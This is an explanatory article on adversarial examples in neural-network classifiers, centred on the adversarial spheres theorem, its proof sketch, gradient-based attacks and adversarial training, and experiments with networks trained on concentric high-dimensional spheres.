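# Ordinary generalisation and adversarial robustness: the adversarial spheres argument and the debate over worst-case errors

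## Two ways to measure a classifier's mistakes

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It might sort photographs by the animal in them, emails into spam and non-spam, or files into malicious and harmless. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn to sort from labelled examples. Engineers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on new examples from the same source, and many are very accurate. Yet almost any picture that such a network classifies correctly has a near-copy that it misclassifies, even though a person sees no difference between the two. Researchers call the near-copy an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats the standard illustration, in which a network recognises a photograph of a panda but mislabels a version whose pixels differ by tiny amounts.

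In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, an early study of adversarial errors, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The network misread 1.64% of the test digits. Carefully chosen changes made it misread every digit in its training set, though they averaged only 0.058 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise nearly twice as strong, at 0.1, caused no errors on those digits, and noise at 0.3 caused errors on 5% of them.

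Szegedy and colleagues were puzzled that a network could generalise well, meaning that it copes with new examples, yet be confused by near-copies of those examples. They suggested that the errors have extremely low probability but are so densely scattered that one lies close to virtually every test case. Standard machine learning methods make errors rarer, but researchers still disagree about whether they will also remove the errors near ordinary inputs or whether that needs separate methods.

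### The error set

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a paper better known as *Adversarial Spheres*, restated the puzzle in terms of a single object. The error set, E, contains every input that the classifier gets wrong, whether or not anyone ever meets that input. Two numbers describe it:

- The error rate, μ(E), is the probability that a random input from the data distribution (the ordinary source of inputs) falls in E.
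- The distance to the nearest error, d(E), is the average of d(x, E) over random inputs x, where d(x, E) is the distance from x to the closest point of E.

The puzzle is that μ(E) and d(E) can both be small. Distance here means straight-line distance, the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. Many papers instead use the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. For the MNIST network above, the average ℓ2 distance to an error was at most about 1.6 (0.058 × √784).

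Papers on defences usually report adversarial robustness at a radius ε, which is the share of inputs with no error within that distance, or P[d(x, E) > ε]. Suppose a test has ten inputs. One is itself an error, so its distance is 0. Two lie at distance 1 from the nearest error, three at distance 2 and four at distance 3. Then the error rate is 10% and the average distance d(E) is 20/10 = 2, while robustness is 70% at ε = 1.5 and 40% at ε = 2.5. Gilmer and colleagues found that the distances in their experiments clustered tightly around the average. When that happens, d(E) is close to the largest radius at which half the inputs have no error within that distance.

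Inputs can also be damaged by accident, for example by camera blur, fog or image compression. Corruption robustness is accuracy on inputs with random damage of this kind. To measure it, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each to pictures from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They described corruption robustness as average-case performance on damage chosen without regard to the classifier, and adversarial robustness as worst-case performance on small changes tailored to it. If fog affected the ten inputs above and the classifier still got six right, its robustness to fog would be 60%, which nobody could have worked out from the ten distances.

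*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) defines corruption robustness and adversarial robustness in terms of the same error set, E. If p is the distribution of natural images and q is the distribution of corrupted ones, corruption robustness is the probability that a random input from q falls outside E, and adversarial robustness is the probability that a random input from p lies further than ε from E. The change from p to q is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. A new camera or a new hospital can also cause such a shift. In the broad sense, robustness means good performance over the ordinary range of inputs, including noisy, corrupted and unfamiliar ones, with no adversary choosing them. Hendrycks and Dietterich noted that many authors wrote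 "robustness" when they meant only the adversarial kind.

### One blot or many dots

A classifier's error rate does not determine how far a typical input is from the nearest error, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a square 100 units on a side, and the errors cover 1% of the area. If the errors form a single disc in the middle, its radius is 5.6 units. A random point is then about 33 units from the nearest error on average, and 98.6% of points have no error within one unit.

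If we break the blot into 10,000 dots, each with a radius of 0.056, and put one at the centre of every 1-by-1 cell, the error rate is still 1%. But the average distance falls to 0.33, a hundredth of what it was, and every point in the square has an error within one unit. Splitting the same area into finer dots would bring the average distance as close to zero as we like.

On the plane, an engineer who knows only the error rate knows very little about the distance to the nearest error. Grouping the scattered errors together could increase that distance without changing the error rate. In high dimensions, grouping them helps much less because of concentration of measure, which means that in many such spaces almost all points lie close to any set of non-negligible size.

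### Searching for errors

Researchers can estimate μ(E) by counting mistakes on a few thousand random inputs, provided errors are not too rare. Estimating d(E) requires a search for the nearest error, and random sampling is a poor way to search. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) points out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. Finding the nearest error exactly is NP-hard in general and takes too much computation for large networks, so researchers rely on approximate attacks.

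Szegedy and colleagues used a general-purpose optimiser, which was slow. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation and a fast attack. A linear model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. In an image with many pixels, this shift can be large even when ε is small. They argued that neural networks are close enough to linear to be vulnerable in the same way. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. On MNIST, a strong network of the day misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits. When they trained such a network on clean and attacked digits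 together, the error rate fell to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, repeats that step many times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point in the allowed region around an input, take a small step that raises the loss, pull the result back into the region if it has strayed outside, and go on from there:

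xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL))

Here α is the step size, ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and Π projects the result back into the region. On MNIST they took 40 steps of 0.01 and let no pixel change by more than 0.3. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the runs on any one image ended at very similar losses. This is decent evidence, though not a guarantee, that other gradient-based attacks will rarely do much better. A successful attack shows that the nearest error is no farther away than the one it found, but a failed attack can mean either that there is no error in the region or that the search missed it.

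In adversarial training, PGD searches for the most damaging allowed change to each example in a batch, and the training step then adjusts the model to do better on the attacked copies. Ordinary training seeks parameters θ that minimise the average of L(θ, x, y), the loss on input x with label y. Adversarial training minimises the average of the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ in the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues used it to train an MNIST network that kept 89% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, and a network for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) that kept 46%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes ordinary training as an average-case approach that is accurate but brittle, and adversarial training as a worst-case approach that is robust but conservative.

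Figures like these hold only relative to a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues ask for one with every defence, because without it the claim that the defence works is either impossible or trivial to refute by experiment. An attacker may want any mistake or only a particular one. A malware author, for example, gains when a filter passes a malicious file as harmless, but not when it flags a harmless file as malicious. The attacker may know every parameter of the model (a white-box attack) or may only be able to send it inputs and watch the outputs (a black-box attack). The attacker may be limited to changing each pixel by a few brightness levels, or to changing a program in ways that keep it running and doing its damage. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks by similar headings and uses the term "evasion attack" for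 altering the inputs of a finished model to change its predictions.

### Wrong compared with what?

In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found three main definitions of an adversarial example in the literature, which differ in what they count as misclassified. Let x be the original input, x′ the altered input, h the classifier's output and c the true label.

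| Definition | x′ is an adversarial example if | Can a perfect classifier have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′): the output is wrong at the new point | No |
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x): the output differs from the old output | Yes |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x): the output differs from the old point's label | Yes |

A perfect classifier that sorts people into minors and adults by their age in days will change its output when one day is added to the age of someone a day short of 18. Under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, the new input is an adversarial example even though the classifier labels it correctly. Under the error-region definition, the classifier has no adversarial examples, because E is empty and the distance to it is infinite.

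The choice seldom matters for photographs. The three conditions coincide if the classifier labels x correctly and the change is too small to alter the true label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, judge that this nearly holds for accurate classifiers in practice.

In other cases the two definitions can give very different results. Diochnos and colleagues analysed rules over on/off switches, where a rule answers yes only if every switch on its list is on. Suppose the true rule lists five switches and the learned rule lists those five and 95 others. From a random setting, it takes about 50 flips to change the learned rule's answer, so the rule looks very robust by the prediction-change definition. But it is fragile by the error-region definition, because turning on whichever of the five shared switches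 are off, two or three on average, makes the right answer yes while the learned rule still answers no.

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition, and d(E) depends on it. Under this definition, a classifier with no errors has no adversarial examples. The dispute is about classifiers with a small but nonzero error rate.

### The two positions

Ford and colleagues defend the generalisation view, which is that adversarial examples are the nearest of the same errors that noise and unfamiliar conditions already expose. If they are right, the main way to remove adversarial examples is to lower ordinary error, measured broadly.

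On the worst-case view, adversarial robustness needs objectives, tests and research of its own, because a search can find errors that hardly register in an average. Carlini and colleagues give one reason for it when they call adversarial robustness a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance": classifiers with superhuman accuracy on ordinary inputs can drop to the level of random guessing under attack. (Nicholas Carlini is an author of both papers, so these are positions more than parties.)

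Researchers disagree on four points. The first is whether photographs resemble the high-dimensional spaces in which even a small error rate forces errors close to most inputs. The second is how much ordinary accuracy is lost through adversarial training, and whether its gains extend beyond the attacks used in training. The third is whether models become harder to attack as they make fewer ordinary mistakes. The fourth is how strong an attacker to assume, which matters a good deal because random sampling finds errors in proportion to μ(E), while a capable attacker searches for the nearest one.

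## The adversarial spheres theorem

Gilmer and colleagues studied an artificial dataset of two high-dimensional spheres and proved that a classifier's error rate on a sphere sets an upper limit on how far a typical point on it is from an error. If a classifier gets even 1% of the points on one sphere wrong, most points on that sphere must lie close to an error, whatever shape the error set takes. The proof uses only the geometry of the sphere, so it holds for any kind of classifier. On the plane, by contrast, the error rate gives almost no idea of this distance.

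### The dataset

Each input is a point in n-dimensional space, given as a list of n numbers. It lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, an inner one of radius 1 and an outer one of radius 1.3. Each sphere is equally likely, and points are spread evenly over it. The label is the sphere that the point is on. To make an example, a program draws n independent numbers from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and divides each by the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a point on the inner sphere. For a point on the outer sphere, it then multiplies each number by 1.3.

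Comparing a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 classifies every point correctly. The labels contain no noise and there are no borderline cases, so any mistake comes from the classifier. Gilmer and colleagues wanted a problem in which they knew the distribution exactly, could adjust the difficulty by changing n, and could build models that make no errors. They chose the radius 1.3 arbitrarily.

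The task is difficult for a method that relies on similar examples because, in high dimensions, a point on the outer sphere is usually closer to points on the inner sphere than to others on its own. Two random points are about 1.41 apart if both are on the inner sphere, 1.84 if both are on the outer sphere, and 1.64 if one is on each. As *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example will fail on the outer sphere.

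The dataset can also be used to test a popular explanation of adversarial examples, that they lie off the data manifold (the set of inputs that the data source can produce). This is hard to check for photographs, because nobody can say exactly which arrays of pixels are possible photographs, but easy for the spheres. All the errors in the theorem lie on the inner sphere, so each is an input that could have turned up in an ordinary test.

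### The statement

Let p be a classifier's accuracy on the inner sphere, where p is at least 0.5 and less than 1. Let E be the set of points on the inner sphere that it gets wrong, so that μ(E) = 1 − p. Theorem 5.1 of the paper is then:

d(E) ≤ O(Φ⁻¹(p)/√n)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because 99% of standard normal numbers fall below 2.33. The O means "up to a constant factor", and the constant is the same for every model and every n. The calculation below shows that the constant is close to 1 when the error rate is small.

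The right-hand side depends only on the classifier's accuracy and the dimension. Widening the gap between the classes, for example by giving the outer sphere a radius of 10, would therefore not change the limit on the inner sphere.

The same argument works on the outer sphere, with all distances 1.3 times as large. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, extend it to the whole dataset by noting that at least half of a classifier's errors must fall on one of the two spheres. The other sphere may have none, and if a classifier errs only on outer points, every inner point is at least 0.3 from the nearest of those errors.

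### Step one: a cap is the best shape

The isoperimetric inequality in the plane is the result that a disc has the shortest boundary of all figures with a given area. So a disc also gains the least area when we add a thin margin all the way round. The sphere has a similar inequality, with caps in place of discs. A cap is the part of a sphere on one side of a flat cut, such as the part of a globe north of a line of latitude.

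*Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets* (Klartag, 2025) gives the version of the isoperimetric inequality used in the proof. If any set A on the sphere has the same size as a cap, then for every distance r, the points within r of A make up at least as large a share of the sphere as the points within r of the cap.

Now let A be the error set E, and let C be a cap with the same error rate. At every r, at least as many points have an error within r under E as under C, so

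P[d(x, E) > r] ≤ P[d(x, C) > r] for every r.

The average of a distance equals the area under the curve of P[distance > r] plotted against r. The curve for E lies on or below the curve for C at every r, so d(E) ≤ d(C). No error set has a greater average distance than a cap of the same size, so we only need to work out the distance for caps.

### Step two: how far down the cap reaches

The sphere looks the same from every direction, so we can centre the cap on the positive first axis. The cap is then the set of points whose first coordinate x₁, which we call the height, exceeds some number b. To find b, we need to know how the heights of random points are distributed.

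The average height is 0, by symmetry. The squares of the n coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the average of x₁² is 1/n, which is the variance. Klartag also gives the exact density of √n·x₁, which is proportional to

(1 − x²/n)^((n−3)/2).

As n grows, this approaches e^(−x²/2), the bell curve. In high dimensions the height of a random point is therefore approximately normally distributed with variance 1/n, and it exceeds α/√n with probability about 1 − Φ(α). For the cap to have size μ, we need α = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) and b ≈ α/√n.

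The normal approximation is good at n = 500. *Bounding distributional errors via density ratios* (2019) quotes a bound by Diaconis and Freedman under which the two distributions differ by at most 4/(n − 4), or 0.008, in the probability they give to any event. An error of 0.008 would be large for an event with a probability of 0.01, but the edge of a 1% cap is at a height of 0.1039 under the exact density and 0.1040 under the normal approximation.

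### Step three: the average distance

For a point below the edge of the cap, at height x₁ < b, the nearest point of the cap is straight up the line of longitude, at height b. Near the equator the surface of the sphere runs almost parallel to the axis, so the distance is almost exactly the difference in height, b − x₁. For instance, the straight-line distance from the equator to a height of 0.104 is 0.1041. Inside the cap the distance is 0.

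If Z is a standard normal number, the average distance to the cap is therefore about 1/√n times the average of max(α − Z, 0). That average is the integral of (α − z)φ(z) from −∞ to α, where φ is the height of the bell curve. The first term gives αΦ(α). The second gives φ(α), because the slope of φ at z is −zφ(z). So for any error set of size μ,

d(E) ≤ about [αΦ(α) + φ(α)]/√n, with α = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ).

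When errors are rare, the bracket is almost equal to α. At a 1% error rate it is 2.330, while α is 2.326. This gives the simpler form, d(E) at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, which Gilmer and colleagues plot in their paper. At an error rate of 50% the simpler form breaks down. It would put the average distance at zero, but if the errors fill a hemisphere the average is about 0.4/√n. (Readers who check the proof sketch in the paper's appendix will find an extra factor of √2 in the distance and Φ⁻¹(μ) in place of Φ⁻¹(1 − μ). Neither slip affects the theorem.)

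The same steps give a limit on adversarial robustness at a fixed radius ε:

P[d(x, E) > ε] ≤ about Φ(α − ε√n)

### Numbers for 500 dimensions

Gilmer and colleagues ran their main experiments with n = 500, so √n is about 22.4. The table shows how far the average point on the inner sphere can be from the nearest error.

| Error rate | α | Largest possible average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.28 | 0.059 |
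| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 0.104 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 0.138 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 0.166 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.26 | 0.191 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 0.213 |

With a 1% error rate, the average point is at most about 0.10 from a misclassified point. That distance is about a third of the gap between the spheres and less than a tenth of the typical distance between two random points.

Each further tenfold cut in the error rate raises the limit on the distance by less than the one before. To double the limit from its value at 1 in 100, the error rate has to fall to about 1 in 600,000. With the exact distribution, which has slightly thinner tails than the normal one, the figure is nearer 1 in 700,000. For very small error rates, the limit grows very slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of 1/μ. Cutting the number of dimensions from 500 to 125 would also double the limit, with no change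 in the error rate.

The limits on robustness at a fixed radius are just as tight. If a classifier has a 1% error rate, at most 89% of points can have no errors within a distance of 0.05, and at most 54% can have none within 0.10. The limit is 15% at 0.15 and under 2% at 0.20. It falls steeply because the distances to a cap have a spread of only about 1/√n, or 0.045.

### The same error rate in 3 and 150,000 dimensions

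The normal approximation is poor in three dimensions, but Klartag's density gives the exact distribution. When n = 3, its exponent is zero, so every height between −1 and 1 is equally likely. This is Archimedes' result that parallel slices of equal thickness cut equal areas from a sphere. The top 1% of the sphere's area therefore lies above a height of 0.98.

Let θ₀ be the angle between the centre of the cap and its edge. Its cosine is 0.98, so θ₀ is 11.5°. A point at an angle θ from the centre, outside the cap, is 2 sin((θ − θ₀)/2) from the edge in a straight line, and angles near θ have probability density ½ sin θ. Integrating the product from θ₀ to 180° gives

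d(C) = (4/3) cos(θ₀/2) − (2/3) sin θ₀ = 1.19.

The average point is farther from an error than it is from the centre of the sphere. (The normal formula would have given 1.35.)

At the other extreme, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has roughly 150,000 colour values. For n = 150,000, the square root of n is about 387, so the largest possible average distance is 2.330/387, or about 0.006.

| Dimensions | Edge of a 1% cap, in degrees above the equator | Largest possible average distance | Share of points with an error within 0.1, at least |
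|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.5° | 1.19 | 2.2% |
| 500 | 6.0° | 0.104 | 46% |
| 150,000 | 0.3° | 0.006 | practically 100% |

The error rate is 1% in every row and the errors always have the best possible shape. Only the number of dimensions changes.

### Why the shape cannot help

On the plane, gathering scattered dots into a single blot raised the average distance to the nearest error a hundredfold. On a high-dimensional sphere, the errors can also be gathered into a single cap, but almost every point on the sphere is close to that cap.

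This is because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near the equator. In three dimensions, 10% of the surface is within a height of 0.1 of the equator, compared with 97.5% in 500 dimensions. A cap centred on the pole of the 500-dimensional sphere therefore has to stretch most of the way to the equator to hold even 1% of the points. Any direction can serve as the axis, so the same is true of every cap.

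This is an instance of concentration of measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues set out the formal definition in terms of the largest share of a space that can lie farther than a distance ε from a set that holds at least half of the space. In a space with strong concentration, that share falls very quickly as ε grows. On the sphere it falls exponentially in nε². At n = 500, no more than about 1.3% of points can be farther than 0.1 from a set that holds half the sphere.

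*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, states the expansion theorem only for sets that cover at least half the sphere. Error sets are usually much smaller, so the theorem as stated does not apply to a classifier with a 1% error rate. The isoperimetric inequality for sets of any size does apply. In 500 dimensions, expanding a 1% error set by 0.104 in every direction makes it cover at least about half the sphere. Expanding it by a further 0.1 leaves at most 1.3% of the sphere uncovered.

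A bad shape can still bring the errors closer. Suppose the 1% in 500 dimensions consists of two caps of 0.5% at opposite poles. Each cap has its edge at a height of 2.58/√n, and the average distance to the nearest error falls from 0.104 to 0.080. If the errors form a thin band around the equator, the average falls to 0.035. If they are scattered over the whole sphere in ever finer dots, it can get as close to zero as we like.

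The theorem therefore sets a maximum distance to the nearest error but no minimum. It also guarantees only that a nearby error exists, not that an attacker can find it.

### Two consequences

Gilmer and colleagues draw two conclusions for the spheres. The first is that the only way to make adversarial examples rarer is to lower the ordinary error rate. Strictly, this holds only for a classifier whose errors are already about as far from typical points as the theorem allows. If the errors are scattered, rearranging them could increase the distance up to that limit without changing the error rate. The networks they trained were close to the limit, so rearranging their errors would have gained little.

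Anyone testing a defence on this dataset can use the limit to check their results. If a developer reports an error rate of 1% on the inner sphere in 500 dimensions and an average distance of 0.2 to the nearest error, the distance must be wrong, because no classifier with that error rate can exceed about 0.104. Most likely the attack failed to find the nearer errors.

The second conclusion is that adversarial errors have nothing special about them as a class. Here we can apply the isoperimetric inequality to the correctly classified points instead of the errors. With a 1% error rate, they make up 99% of the sphere, and points far from so large a set are very rare. The average distance from an error to the nearest correctly classified point is at most

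[φ(α)/μ − α]/√n,

which is 0.015 for n = 500. An error that turns up by chance in an ordinary test is therefore, on average, within 0.015 of a point that the classifier gets right. Seen from that point, it is an adversarial example.

Gilmer and colleagues infer that there is no hope of finding a mark that shows an adversarial example has been tampered with. If they are right, the only thing that could distinguish attacked inputs for a filter is that the classifier gets them wrong. The geometry supports most of this inference, because on the spheres, errors from an attack and errors from chance belong to the same set, are equally possible as natural inputs, and lie close to correct points. But the inequality does not rule out every statistical difference between them. An attack that stops at the first error will land right at the edge of the error set, whereas chance errors lie a little way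 inside. A filter might in principle detect this difference for one particular attack, though an attacker who knew about the filter could go a little further in.

Both conclusions are about the spheres. The argument also holds for normally distributed data, and Ford and colleagues use this to apply it to noisy images. It does not automatically hold for photographs.

### Classifiers with no errors

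The theorem requires p to be less than 1, so it does not apply to a classifier that makes no mistakes. Głuch and Urbanke give the example of a rule that compares a point's distance from the centre with 1.15. Moving any point on either sphere by less than 0.15 leaves the rule's answer unchanged and correct, in any number of dimensions.

Some later accounts get this wrong. In their review of earlier work, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues write that Gilmer's team showed that adversarial examples exist on the spheres "even for an optimal classifier". A few pages later, they note that an ideal classifier cannot have adversarial examples under the error-region definition, which is the one the theorem uses. The claim also fails under the prediction-change definition. The rule above changes its answer only if a point moves at least 0.15, whatever the dimension. In 150,000 dimensions, that is 25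 times the largest possible average distance to the nearest error for a classifier with a 1% error rate. Zhao is less clear than the original on the same point, and states the limit for any accuracy above one half without excluding an accuracy of 1. At that value, Φ⁻¹(p) is infinite, so the limit rules nothing out.

The mistake may come from confusion with other theorems that do cover perfect classifiers. One theorem in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) is about classes that share a single sphere. If a class takes up enough of the sphere, but less than half, nearly every point in it lies close to the class boundary, whatever the boundary's shape. Even a perfect classifier has to change its answer at that boundary, because the correct answer changes there. On the concentric spheres, each class has its own sphere, so the boundary can run through the empty space between them.

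Gilmer and colleagues draw a similar contrast with an earlier result that applied even to perfect classifiers. They say they did not set out to find a dataset that was hard to solve, and that enough data and a suitable type of model can eliminate adversarial examples on the spheres dataset.

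## What networks trained on the spheres did

The theorem limits how far a typical point can be from an error at a given error rate, but it does not determine how low an error rate training can reach or whether a trained network's errors are as far away as the theorem allows. Gilmer and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the spheres to find out.

### A network with no errors in 20 million tests

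Gilmer and colleagues began with a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. In this standard design, units pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. They trained the network on 500-dimensional spheres for a million steps, with 50 fresh points at each step, or 50 million points in all. Then they tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere, and it classified all 20 million correctly.

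If a network makes no errors on 10 million random points from one sphere, its error rate there is very probably below 3 in 10 million. (A network with exactly that rate would make no errors on such a test about one time in 20.) By the usual standards of machine learning, the trained network had solved the problem.

Adversarial Spheres searched for errors with an adapted form of PGD. After every step, the attack rescaled the point to its original distance from the centre, rather than pulling it back into a small region around the original. The point therefore stayed on its own sphere, where it kept its true label and was as likely as any other point to turn up in an ordinary test. To find a nearby error, the attack stopped at the first misclassified point. To find the worst error, it ran until the loss stopped rising.

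The nearest error to a point was 0.18 away on average, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points is about 1.25 apart. A typical point was therefore much closer to an error than to any other point in a large random sample, even though 20 million random tests had missed these errors.

The theorem would have allowed a greater average distance than the measured 0.18. At an error rate of 3 in 10 million, the limit is about 0.22, and it is higher if the true rate is lower. A cap of errors at an average distance of 0.18 would cover about 3 in 100,000 points of the inner sphere, so the test would have found nearly 300 errors. Because it found none, the network's error set must have been far smaller than that cap, even though it was just as close to typical points. PGD can only overestimate the distance to the nearest error, so the true average may be even further below the limit.

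When Gilmer and colleagues let the search leave the sphere, it found errors even closer to the starting point. The nearest point between the two spheres that the network assigned to the outer one was, on average, 0.08 from the start and 1.07 from the centre. A perfect classifier could have kept assigning points to the inner sphere out to 1.15. So this network made errors both on and off the data manifold, and a filter that rejected every input off the spheres would have stopped only some of the attacks.

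"Adversarial Spheres" also plots the network's answers on flat slices through the centre. On a slice in two random directions, the boundary was almost the ideal circle. On a slice through one of the worst errors, the boundary was badly warped, and the network confidently classified points more than 2 units from the centre as belonging to the inner sphere. On a slice through two such errors, it misclassified the entire outer circle. Random tests did not reveal this, because a random point in 500 dimensions almost never lies close to any particular slice.

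Dimension made a large difference. In two dimensions, a network trained on 100 points made no errors on a dense grid of test points. Such a grid can't cover a whole sphere in higher dimensions, so Gilmer and colleagues used attacks to search for errors. They could train ReLU networks in which the attacks found no errors only up to about 60 dimensions. Failed attacks are weaker evidence than a full grid, but the results suggest that high dimension, and not just the concentric shape, causes near-perfect networks to have errors close to typical points.

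Part of the trouble may have come from batch normalisation, which Gilmer and colleagues used in their network. It rescales the signals inside a network using averages over each batch of training examples. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) repeats the experiment in two dimensions with 500 training points. The network reached zero training error at learning rates up to 0.1 without batch normalisation, but with it, training failed at a learning rate of only 0.01 and the network was slightly less robust. Because the original experiment used 500 dimensions, we can't tell from this result how much of the 0.18 is due to batch normalisation.

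### Three designs near the limit

To test whether errors usually lie close to the limit, Gilmer and colleagues compared three network designs, all in 500 dimensions: the ReLU network above, a much larger ReLU network with eight layers and over 29 million parameters, and a simple "quadratic network", described below. They trained each design on five sizes of training set, from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. At various stages of training, they estimated the error rate on the inner sphere from 100,000 random points, and the average distance to the nearest error by running 1,000 small steps of PGD from each of 100 random points.

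All the networks lay close to the curve for a cap, the best possible shape for a set of errors. A few appeared slightly above the curve, which the theorem rules out, so those points must reflect noise in the estimates or searches that missed the nearest error. The large ReLU network did about as well as the quadratic one, although nothing in its design forces its errors into a simple shape.

This comparison is the experimental basis for the claim that only a lower error rate would make the spheres networks more robust. But it used 100,000 samples, so it only covers error rates down to about 1 in 100,000. The plot omits more accurate networks, including the ReLU network that made no errors in 20 million tests. That network's average distance of 0.18 is at most about four-fifths of the limit, so near-perfect networks may have more room for improvement than the comparison suggests.

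### A network simple enough to solve

Gilmer and colleagues could write down the full error set of the quadratic network, which nobody can do for a ReLU network with more than a million parameters. The quadratic network has one hidden layer, in which each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and squares it. The output layer adds up the squares, multiplies the total by one number and adds another. With 500 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, the network has 500,002 parameters, but most of them turn out not to matter.

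If W is the matrix of hidden weights, the output is w·‖Wx‖² + b. A standard result of linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, says that any matrix amounts to a rotation, a separate stretch along each axis and a second rotation. The last rotation does not affect the length, so it drops out. In the rotated coordinates z, the output is w(s₁²z₁² + … + sₙ²zₙ²) + b, where the sᵢ are the stretches. The network changes its answer where this equals zero, which we can rewrite as

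α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + αₙzₙ² = 1, with αᵢ = −w·sᵢ²/b.

This is an ellipsoid centred on the origin, with half-width 1/√αᵢ along axis i. The network classifies every point correctly only if the ellipsoid contains the inner sphere and fits inside the outer one. So every half-width must be between 1 and R = 1.3, which means every coefficient αᵢ must be between 1/R² = 0.592 and 1. Even one coefficient above 1 causes errors on the inner sphere, and even one below 0.592 causes errors on the outer sphere.

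The network can therefore be perfect, and we can check whether it is by looking at 500 numbers, with no need for a search.

### Wrong coefficients, right answers

A quadratic network can have many coefficients outside the allowed range and still make almost no mistakes. The error rate on the inner sphere follows from the way the dataset is built. A random point on that sphere is a list of independent standard normal numbers uᵢ divided by its own length. The network gets it wrong if Σαᵢuᵢ² is greater than Σuᵢ², or in other words if Σ(αᵢ − 1)uᵢ² is greater than 0. That sum has mean M and variance S², where

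M = Σ(αᵢ − 1) and S² = 2Σ(αᵢ − 1)².

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms is roughly normal, so the error rate is about Φ(M/S). (These are the formulas in the paper's appendix. The version in the main text leaves out a square root and a minus sign.)

Suppose that half of the 500 coefficients are 0.5 and half are 1.1. All 500 are wrong: the first half are too low and the second half too high. Then

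- M = 250 × (−0.5) + 250 × 0.1 = −100
- S² = 2 × (250 × 0.25 + 250 × 0.01) = 130, so S is about 11.4
- M/S is about −8.8, which gives an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁸.

The normal approximation is poor this far out in the tail. The exact error rate on the inner sphere is far lower, about 5 × 10⁻³⁴, and the rate on the outer sphere is lower still, so no feasible random test would find a mistake.

A typical point is nevertheless only about 0.36 from an error. Let q be the share of a point's squared length that lies in the 250 coordinates with coefficient 1.1. On the inner sphere, the weighted sum is 0.5(1 − q) + 1.1q = 0.5 + 0.6q, which exceeds 1 and causes an error only if q is above 5/6. For random points, q is almost always close to 1/2, with a spread of about 0.03, so it practically never reaches 5/6. But an attacker can raise q to 5/6 by turning a typical point 21 degrees towards those 250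 coordinates, which is a straight-line move of 0.36 on a sphere of radius 1. If an error set of the same size formed a cap, the distance would be about 0.52.

The network answers correctly because the coefficients average 0.8, in the middle of the allowed range. At a typical point the squared coordinates are all small, so the sum is close to the average of the coefficients and the individual mistakes cancel out. They cancel more reliably as the number of dimensions grows.

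For the same reason, a network can make very few errors while using only part of its input. By the central limit estimate, a classifier that uses only half of 3,000 coordinates can have an error rate of 10⁻¹⁴ or less. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units on 2,000-dimensional spheres. It was too small to be perfect, because at least 1,000 of its coefficients had to be zero. Its estimated error rates were still only 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one. The researchers concluded that a network may have to be much larger to make no errors than to make very few.

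### Unlimited data, limited data and a perfect start

Gilmer and colleagues trained the quadratic network the same way as the ReLU network, on 500-dimensional spheres with fresh points at every step. All 500 coefficients ended up in the allowed range, so the error set was empty and the network had no adversarial examples on either sphere. They used no adversarial training or other defence.

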